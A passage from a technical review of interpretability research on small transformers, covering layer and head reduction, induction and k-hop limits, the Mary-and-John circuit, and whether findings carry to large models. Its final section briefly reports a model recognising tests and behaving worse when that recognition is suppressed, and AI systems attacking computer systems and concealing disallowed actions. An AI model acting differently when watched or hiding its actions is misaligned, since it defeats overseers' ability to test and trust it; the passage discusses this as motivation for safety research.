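The researchers also tested how easy the parts are to understand. They gave a language model several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The parts did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The parts did better than transcoders trained on the final predictions.

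Transcoders and parameter decomposition differ most clearly in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into many narrow ones. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Counted the same way, parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times the standard number available. This stability makes it less likely that the number of pieces is just a result of the researcher's settings, though the number could still be wrong.

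Editing the model is another way to check a decomposition, because changing a real mechanism should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and replaced its output direction with the one for the letter "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They picked this example because the relevant pieces were unusually easy to isolate. A conventional small trained correction to the same matrix had fewer side effects than this edit when trained on 947 examples. When trained on only 10, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports better results from training only the one piece whose description mentioned no language but German.

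Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on SimpleStories and found cleaner pieces and circuits, though limited to a much narrower range of text. Neither model has known parts to compare the pieces with. The sparse TinyStories model could provide them, because each neuron's key and value correspond to one rank-one piece in each of the MLP's two matrices. Decomposing that model would show how many of its neurons the method recovers. The result would be easier to interpret than the comparison of autoencoders with transcoders, because parameter decomposition works on the model's own matrices without learning to imitate the MLP.

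## What is gained and lost by removing layers, heads, MLPs and normalisation

Most of the small models described so far are easier to interpret because they have fewer layers or heads than GPT-2, or leave out MLPs or LayerNorm. But a reduced model may be unable to do the task, may fail to learn it, or may solve it in a way that an ordinary transformer would not.

### One layer and the induction task

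Fewer layers mean fewer routes from input to output. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, path expansion gives 13 routes for one layer, 169 for two and 28,561 for four. In a one-layer model, no route passes through two heads, so a researcher can study each head separately.

This also means that no head can use another head's output, which an induction head has to do. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model can solve the task only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

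The proof imagines two people. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob needs one of them, but only Alice may send a message. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least k bits. Now they write a text together. Bob writes a 0 before each of Alice's bits, except that he writes a question mark before the one he needs, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob needs the second, the text is

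`0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`

The token after the earlier question mark is Bob's bit, so a model that solves the induction task would give him the answer.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the text, and Bob can compute it by combining averages over parts of the text. For each head, Alice only has to send the average over her own tokens and the total weight they received. The length of this message is a constant times heads × width × precision, and the limit requires it to be at least k bits. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can mix Bob's tokens into the vectors at Alice's positions, so she can't compute those vectors alone.

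The theorem rules out less than its title suggests. In the proof, a single head of width 128 with 16-bit numbers lets Alice send at least 6,000 bits, so the bound doesn't apply to texts shorter than about 12,000 tokens. For short texts, the better evidence comes from training experiments by Bietti and colleagues, cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which two-layer models learned an induction task and one-layer models struggled. In the two-layer model of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), cutting the first-layer heads' direct path to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training those heads contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

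### Eight hops in five layers

Some tasks need more than two layers. In an earlier paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford and colleagues studied the k-hop task, which repeats the induction step k times. Take this text:

`H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A`

The last token is A. The previous A is followed by B, so one hop leads to B. The B before that one is followed by C, so two hops lead to C, and eight hops lead to I.

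A model could use one layer per hop, but it doesn't have to. The first two layers work like an ordinary induction head and find the one-hop target of every position at once. From then on, each position looks up the pointer stored at the place its own pointer leads to, which doubles the number of hops:

| After layer | The last position points to | Token there | Hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | position 16 | B | 1 |
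| 3 | position 14 | C | 2 |
| 4 | position 10 | E | 4 |
| 5 | position 2 | I | 8 |

In general, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each are enough for k hops, so five layers are enough for eight hops. For six hops, the model keeps a second pointer and moves it only by two and by four.

The evidence that depth must grow this way is weaker. The proof applies to models whose width times number of heads is well below k, and it assumes an unproven conjecture about how quickly parallel computers can tell one long cycle from two shorter ones. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) studies a harder task in which each step takes a second input. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), a lower bound on depth has been proven for this harder kind of composition, but it appeared to be an open question in 2025 whether one holds for plain k-hop reasoning.

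Training results fit the formula well. Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with two to six layers, four heads and a width of 128 on texts of 100 tokens, mixing all values of k up to 16. The two-layer model learned a single hop but had an error rate of at least 10% on longer chains. The three-layer model handled two hops with an error rate under 1%, and each further layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow, up to 16 with six layers. The attention patterns resembled the pointers in the proof, but this comparison involved no interventions.

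Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, but it took more parameters. The wider two-layer model has 1.6 million, and the three-layer model has about 612,000. These texts are also shorter than the models are wide, so shallow models may have succeeded partly by storing much of the text at one position.

A model can make up for having fewer layers by writing out intermediate steps. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model that writes before answering must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very large. The deduction model writes out its chain of rules, which lets its two layers handle five steps.

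### One head or eight

At a fixed width, an attention layer with one head has as many weights as a layer with eight, but it computes only one attention pattern instead of eight.

Reducing a layer to one head matters when a position has to read from two places at once. If a head attends equally to the values 7 and 9 and averages them, it writes 8, the same as for 6 and 10. Two heads can write the numbers into separate dimensions. A single head could keep them distinct by using a different vector for each number and unequal attention weights, but that is harder to learn and to interpret.

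More heads also make each head smaller. In a model of width 128, a single head has 128 dimensions, while each of eight heads has 16. A head's attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices. The rank of that product, the number of independent directions it can compare, is at most the head's dimension. A 16-dimensional head can't compute the plain dot product of two arbitrary 128-dimensional vectors, because differences outside its 16 directions don't affect the score.

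Large weights can partly make up for low rank. A head can match 100 tokens using two dimensions if it places them evenly around a circle, because each token then scores highest with itself. Neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, so a neighbour's score is only 0.002 below an exact match. To give the match e⁵ (about 150) times as much attention as a neighbour, the head has to multiply its scores by roughly 2,500, compared with 5 if every token had its own dimension.

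*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) notes that BERT-large, with a width of 1,024 and mostly 128-token training texts, got worse with more than eight heads, the point beyond which each head's dimension is smaller than the text length. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) gave six-layer, eight-head models a list of points with their values under an unknown linear rule and asked for the value of a new point. The models failed unless each head had nearly as many dimensions as the points did. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) constructed a function that one full-rank head can compute, but that low-rank heads can approximate only if their number grows exponentially with the width. Extra layers get around this for short texts, but Amsel and colleagues conjecture that long texts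 require full rank.

When a model has many heads, one behaviour can spread over several of them, as attention to recent tokens did in the 67-million-parameter model, and removing one head may change little. Researchers have the opposite problem in a model with a single head, where several behaviours share the same matrices and removing the head breaks them all.

The mechanism may lie outside even a head's own query and key matrices. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) fixed these matrices at their random starting values and trained the rest of the model. It still reached 96.73% on a k-hop task, against 99.99% for normal training. The other weights had evidently learned to write vectors that the random matrices would match.

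### Models without MLPs

Dropping the MLPs removes two thirds of the weights in each layer and the only nonlinear step designed to process each position separately, but it lets researchers expand the model into paths, as Elhage and colleagues did. Models without MLPs still do well on tasks that consist of matching and copying. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs can implement a basic induction head, and the deduction model has this architecture.

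Transformers can also store facts without MLPs, which is more surprising because researchers often locate a language model's factual knowledge in them. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) uses prompts that hide a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. It proves that one attention layer can store all the facts without an MLP if it is wide enough and its number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

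In this construction, "France" raises the logits of everything the model has stored about France, including Paris and the French president, while "capital" raises the logits of every capital. Paris gets the highest logit because both words raise it. When the model has an MLP, attention can instead combine the two tokens, and the MLP can then look up the answer. In experiments with 1,024 facts, MLP weights could replace attention weights with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as enough attention remained to find the subject and relation.

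Voting depends on each relation having its own set of answers. It can't subtract digits modulo 10, where every digit can be the answer to many questions. If we add up the right answer's score over all 100 pairs of digits, each digit's vote for each possible answer occurs exactly once. The same is true if we add up the scores of the answer that is one too high. The two totals are therefore equal, so the right answer can't score higher every time. A model needs something nonlinear, either an MLP or attention weights that depend on the digits. Two heads in the modular addition model use such attention weights to multiply.

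Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how much they stored. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even without MLPs. Removing MLPs without replacing their weights still reduces total capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small would hold about 250 million bits with all 124 million parameters and about 135 million bits with the 68 million left after removing its MLPs.

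Two smaller experiments point in different directions. In a one-layer comparison with equal numbers of parameters, *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) found that attention-only models memorised better than models with an MLP, but it attributes this to the constraints of its training setup. Dong and colleagues kept the MLPs but froze them at random values:

| Model | k-hop | Retrieval | Memorising random pairs | Bits per trainable parameter |
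|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| MLPs frozen | 99.89% | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Queries and keys frozen | 96.73% | 97.01% | 69% | 2.25 |

The drop to 19% can't be explained by a missing nonlinearity, because the frozen MLPs still provide one. The model had only half as many trainable parameters, but it also stored much less in each of them, possibly because the random MLPs disturbed what attention had stored. If so, a model with no MLPs would do better. The results for k-hop and retrieval are clearer, and show that trained MLPs contribute almost nothing to either task.

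### Taking LayerNorm out

Even after folding, LayerNorm still divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, so each head's effect depends on what the others write. Suppose one head writes (3, −3, 0, 0) and another writes (0, 0, 4, −4), and a token's logit is the first coordinate after normalisation. The sum has a standard deviation of 3.54, so the logit is 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. Direct logit attribution assigns all 0.85 to the first head. But without the second head, the standard deviation would be 2.12 and the logit 1.41, so the second head lowers the logit by 0.57 even though it writes nothing to the first coordinate.

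*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error of direct logit attribution for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On average, the method missed a head's true direct effect by 49% of the effect's typical size. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) introduced the method for making a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. It replaces each LayerNorm's standard deviation with a constant, the average over ordinary text. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so Heimersheim replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained briefly after each change. The LayerNorms before the MLPs went first, then those feeding queries and keys, then those feeding values, and then the final one. The first token needed its own constant for a while because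 its vector is much larger than the others. The process used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one A100.

Baroni and colleagues added a penalty for uneven vector sizes and extended the method to all four GPT-2 models. These are their losses on OpenWebText:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
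| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The right baseline for a model without LayerNorm is one fine-tuned on the same text with LayerNorm kept, because fine-tuning alone lowers the loss. Compared with this baseline, the loss of Heimersheim's best small model without LayerNorm was 0.034 higher on OpenWebText and 0.05 higher on the Pile. Heimersheim estimates that the increase on the Pile is like that from shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation steps from another model of GPT-2's size, which used a different attention function, and raised the loss by only 0.009.

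On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm has a mean loss of 130, because it is extremely overconfident on a few sequences. The medium model without LayerNorm is also more confident than the original, and three neurons that normally regulate its confidence no longer have any effect. These neurons worked by changing the size of the residual stream, which LayerNorm's division turned into a change in all the logits. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap in loss.

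Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a fast linear estimate of what activation patching would find, more accurate. So other nonlinear parts of the model must cause most of its error.

Another approach replaces normalisation with a fixed function applied to each activation separately. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a well-chosen function can outperform normalisation. This helps interpretability less, because the function is nonlinear and contributions still don't add up exactly.

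### Three separate costs

Poor accuracy after a simplification can have two quite different causes, and good accuracy can hide a third cost.

Sometimes no setting of the weights can solve the task, however long the model is trained. The one-layer bound and the argument about voting describe limits of this kind. A failed run alone can't establish such a limit, since another run might succeed, and one success is enough to rule the limit out.

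In other cases a solution exists but training rarely finds it. The two-layer deduction model succeeded in about 20% of runs, compared with 80% for the larger one. *LENS* (2026) replaced LayerNorm and softmax in small Pythia models. The altered 14-million-parameter model did worse than the standard one when trained from scratch, but recovered most of the difference when it started from trained weights, so the architecture could express a better solution than training from scratch had found. More seeds, more data or easier examples may help. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses a simplified model that learns k-fold composition in 1 + log₂ k layers, learning 1 hop, then 2, then 4 and so on.

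A reduced model may also work differently from an ordinary one. GPT-2 without LayerNorm predicts text almost as well but no longer has confidence neurons, and holding the attention constant in a modular addition model changed the formula it uses to compute logits. Measuring accuracy can't detect these differences, so a researcher has to run the same interventions on the reduced and unreduced models and compare the results.

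### Shrinking a model for a new task

Consider an invented task that combines looking things up with arithmetic:

`D4A7F2C9|A-C=`

Each letter has a digit, and the model must subtract C's digit from A's, modulo 10. Here 7 − 9 is −2, so the answer is 8. If the digits are random, every answer is equally common and guessing is right 10% of the time.

A sensible starting point is nanoGPT's laptop size, with four layers, four heads, a width of 128, MLPs and LayerNorm, or about 790,000 weights in the layers. If this model can't learn the task, the data or training settings probably need attention first. Once it can, the researcher removes one thing at a time and trains perhaps 20 seeds at each step with the same budget. The arguments above suggest what to expect:

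| Change | Likely obstacle | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers to 2, then 1 | each digit must receive its letter before the search | 2 work, 1 fails |
| 4 heads to 2, then 1 | the last position must look up two letters | 2 work, 1 works in few runs |
| No MLP in layer 1, then none at all | adding votes can't subtract modulo 10 | only the first can go |
| No LayerNorm | none in the task itself | works, perhaps with a lower learning rate |

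In the expected solution, one first-layer head copies each token to the next position, so the 7 receives the A before it and the equals sign receives the C. The other head copies the A to the equals sign from three positions back. In the second layer, each head finds one of the two digits, and the MLP subtracts them. A one-layer model might also succeed if it had a head for nearly every position, because the heads could then collect the whole 13-token prompt and the MLP could find the digits and subtract them.

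With eight possible letters, the vocabulary has 21 tokens. In TransformerLens, the reduced model would be:

```python
cfg = HookedTransformerConfig(
    n_layers=2, n_heads=2, d_model=128, d_head=64, d_mlp=512,
    d_vocab=21, n_ctx=13, act_fn="relu", normalization_type=None)
model = HookedTransformer(cfg)

def no_mlp(out, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(out)

model.add_perma_hook("blocks.0.hook_mlp_out", no_mlp)
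```

The permanent hook disables the first layer's MLP during training and analysis, leaving about 262,000 active weights in the layers. Halving the width would reduce this to about 66,000.

If models with one head per layer learn the task in 2 of 20 runs and models with two heads learn it in 18, the two-head model is usually the better one to study. The extra head takes little effort to interpret, and the mechanism is less likely to be a rare accident of training. The researcher should then patch the same activation in this model and in the four-layer one, for example by replacing what the first layer added at the 7 with its value from a prompt where that digit belongs to B. If the patch makes the answer wrong in the small model but not in the large one, the large model finds the digit in some other way, and the researcher should undo the last simplification made before the two models diverged.

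## Whether the mechanisms carry over to larger models

A researcher who shrinks a model step by step can patch the same activation before and after each change. But a tiny model and a pretrained one usually have no matching activations, so researchers have to compare whole mechanisms. They have studied indirect object identification (the Mary-and-John task) in both kinds of model.

### The Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small

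To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, provide the same information.
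2. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on what they find there to the queries of later heads.
3. Those later heads, the name movers, copy whatever name they attend to. The information in their queries steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position has the larger effect. The induction heads thus have the unusual function here of helping to mark a position in the text instead of predicting the next token.

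The two remaining classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. The two negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. The eight backup name movers take over if the ordinary ones are removed. The whole circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used their understanding of the circuit to make GPT-2 fail. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 then assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause.

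### The same task in a tiny model

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* replaces the sentence with a sequence of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and a second marker. The correct answer is the name that appears only once, so after "John Mary John" it is Mary. The six names in the vocabulary give 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, which left no unseen sequences for testing.

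The models have a width of 8 and no MLPs or LayerNorm. The one-layer versions have roughly 450 weights.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | gives each of the six names a probability of about 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | gives each name in the prompt about 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 100% accuracy |
| 1, without position embeddings | 2 | about 70% accuracy |

In the successful one-layer model, one head writes roughly the sum of the two opening names' vectors. The other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. When Mary is the answer, the total is

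(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The second head's output also has parts that don't fit this description, as the paper acknowledges.

### Why one circuit has 26 heads and the other has two

The paper argues that circuits in pretrained models may be overly complex because those models have to do many tasks at once. It doesn't test this, and a simpler explanation is that the symbolic task is much easier.

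In the symbolic version, the repeated name is always in third place, so a model doesn't have to detect any repetition. One head can add the names in the first two places, and the other can subtract the name in the third:

A + B − B = A

Both heads can choose where to attend from position alone. A single head can't add a name at one position and subtract it at another, because it applies the same value and output matrices at every position. GPT-2 can't rely on position alone, because it learned from ordinary text and its prompts came from 15 sentence templates with the names in different positions.

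The paper reports that the second head attends to the last name and to whichever opening name is not repeated. But a one-layer model of this kind can't direct its attention according to which name is repeated. The query always comes from the same marker, and each key depends only on its own token and position, so the ratio of attention between the opening John and the opening Mary must be the same in "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary".

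Averaging can still produce the reported pattern in a head that does not detect repetition. Suppose the head gives John nine times the weight of Mary wherever the names occur. Over the four possible sequences of these two names, the unrepeated name gets 44% of the attention on average, and the first copy of the repeated name gets 28%. This happens because when Mary is repeated, both copies together take up little attention, which leaves more for John.

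Some of GPT-2's extra heads may also have other causes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which trains a model to work when parts of it are missing. The number of heads also depends on how complete the researchers wanted the circuit to be. They tested a circuit about half the size, without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. They preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like GPT-2 when they removed further heads.

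The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training on many tasks. A better test would be to train the same architecture twice, once only on English sentences of this type and once on those sentences mixed into ordinary text. If the paper is right, the second model should have a larger circuit.

The paper's two-layer model, with one head per layer, is a closer match to GPT-2. Blocking the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, compared with 93 for the values and 27 for the keys. GPT-2's name movers also depend on earlier heads through their queries. It is encouraging that the two models share this type of connection between heads, but they may send different information through it.

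### Induction heads across model sizes

Induction heads are the best evidence that a mechanism from a small model can recur in large ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic, 2022) followed up the two-layer analysis with a study of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, because a model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the later token better.

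In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at about the time induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no abrupt improvement.

Two experiments on small models support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. In the first, Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the previous token's, much like nanochat's smear gate, so that a single layer was enough to form an induction head. One-layer models then showed the jump too. In the second, they removed individual heads from trained models, and most of the loss of in-context learning came from removing induction heads.

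| Models | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | removing heads, changing the architecture | causal |
| Small, with MLPs | the same | causal, but weaker on how much induction heads contribute |
| Large | heads that pass the induction test, timing of the jump | correlational |

Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from the largest models, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Many things change in a model at the point in training when its heads and predictions improve, and some other change might cause both improvements.

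Later work supports the presence of induction heads in larger models but questions their importance. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes that these heads occur in models of many sizes, develop in similar ways, work with previous-token heads and tend to have similar relative positions. Trott also notes debate over how directly they contribute to in-context learning.

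Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed attention heads from 12 language models and tested the models on few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples followed by a new problem. Performance, especially in larger models, depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on small models, because solving a few-shot problem is different from predicting the 500th token better than the 50th. But it limits what researchers can infer from a small model. Although the large model has the same mechanism, the behaviour they care about may depend mostly on something else.

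### The same mechanism in different sizes and families

Comparing two models' circuits head by head is slow and subjective, even if both models solve the Mary-and-John task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to score whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe the algorithm.

One way to compare two models is to make altered copies of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it solves the task, and then check whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own altered copy or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own copy is always closer, and 1 if its own copy is closer only half the time, since the two models then can't be told apart this way.

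They first tried this on 600 transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Each transformer used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The score was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

On the Mary-and-John task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found one mechanism in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. One of those analyses also found that larger models' circuits need more parts, even when the algorithm is the same.

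Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study Pythia-160M to understand how Pythia-2.8b, a model about 17 times larger, does this task. But the method can't yet save them the work of analysing the larger model, because they must already know which parts of both models belong to the circuit to make the altered copies.

The gap between families is also a reason for caution for people who train their own models. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different text and encode position differently, and on this task those differences seem to matter more than size. A small model with the same design and training data as a large one may be a better guide to it than an equally large model from another family.

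### The same mechanism in different seeds

Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. At 16 points during training, Trott measured each head's average attention from a token to the one before it in ten English stories.

The heads appeared at very similar times, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models they emerged slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up attending more strongly to the previous token. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest previous-token head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

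The curves of attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between different seeds of the same model size, and at 0.95 between sizes. These figures overstate the agreement, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use those heads. The study is still good evidence that this simple behaviour develops reliably, and that a researcher shouldn't expect to find it at the same layer and head number in another model.

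McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compares the residual streams of models trained from different seeds. A feature such as "this noun is plural" might lie along one direction in one model and a quite different direction in another. This need not affect the output. If a residual stream is rotated and every matrix that reads or writes it is adjusted to match, the model computes the same function. (LayerNorm complicates this slightly, because it treats one direction differently from the rest.)

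McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed of Pythia-70m and applied it to other seeds. At most layers its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then found the single rotation that best aligned the two models' activations on the same text. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The same approach worked on a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets.

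McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. In the two-layer model, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the models have the same features.

In a more informative measurement on Pythia-70m, McCann checked whether the autoencoder's features were active on the same tokens in different seeds. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The rotation clearly helps, but many features still don't match.

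In the two-layer model, McCann used one seed to predict how much removing each of ten components would affect the other seeds. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these models shared their input and output tables and all solved the task. Two copies of a very small model can thus give the same answers while depending on their parts to different degrees. Researchers generalising from a small model should first check how much of their account holds in another seed, which is quick when training takes minutes.

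### Small models or capable ones

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda wrote TransformerLens and led the modular addition study, so people who work on small models took the change somewhat seriously. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but it now prefers to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be measured on current models.

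Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. In hindsight, the team thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or how much a reduction mattered. It learned more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks, where simpler methods often did as well or better. The same criticism applies to some scores in small-model research. For example, a transcoder may recover a model's neurons better than an autoencoder does, but that doesn't show whether either method would expose a deceptive model.

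The team does not recommend toy models, or even GPT-2 small, for open-ended exploration. It thinks these models differ so much from current systems that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that some projects on small models can be excellent, but wants them to have an especially convincing purpose and proxy task.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason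 is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

These behaviours are strong reasons to study capable models, because small ones don't show them. A two-layer model of letter rules can't recognise that it is being tested, and a model of children's stories has nothing to conceal. Even careful analysis of these small models won't reveal how a large model does these things.

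But the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows why researchers still need small models. The DeepMind team notes that the direction for recognising tests might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened, but nobody understands Claude's computation fully enough to check. In a small model, a researcher can build in two related features, apply the same method and see whether it separates them.

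A method's failure on a small model is also more informative than its success, which may not carry over to a model with a hundred layers. If a method gives wrong answers on two layers, there is little reason to trust it on a larger model without further checks. Drori's experiments on two-layer models, for example, are a reason to be wary of the same pruning method on larger ones.

Researchers can also control a small model's training data. Maltoni and Ferrara could trace their model's letter counting to a flaw in their own program, correct it and train again. Researchers who study a large commercial model usually have one finished copy and can't change its training data. Even researchers at the company that made it can't train 20 more copies to see which findings depend on the random seed.

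Wang and colleagues defend narrow studies by comparing them to work on model organisms in biology, where detailed research on one species has often proved useful for others. The comparison is strongest for mechanisms that handle tasks nearly every language model performs, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and weaker for a circuit that depends on the third name always being the repeated one.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly to the pragmatic approach, arguing that important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories. The commenter worried that a generation of safety researchers was settling for small improvements and no longer trying to understand intelligence. Others replied that most progress comes from small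 improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially.

The DeepMind team accepts part of the objection. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They expect the field to do too much of it, because many researchers find it appealing. They also accept that, if future AI turns out very different from today's language models, it makes sense to work on topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition. Much of what researchers know about superposition began with work on toy models.

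Both sides of the disagreement remain active. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches. Gao's team pursues the ambitious kind with its sparse models and bridges.

The DeepMind team's standard also allows more use of small models than its list of settings suggests. When the aim is understanding, the team accepts a simple proxy task, which is to use the explanation to make a prediction that could be wrong, then test it. The explanation of the bracket circuit passes this test, since it correctly predicted failures on long nested lists. Trying the same lists on a much larger model would take an afternoon, and a different pattern of errors would suggest that the larger model counts brackets in another way.
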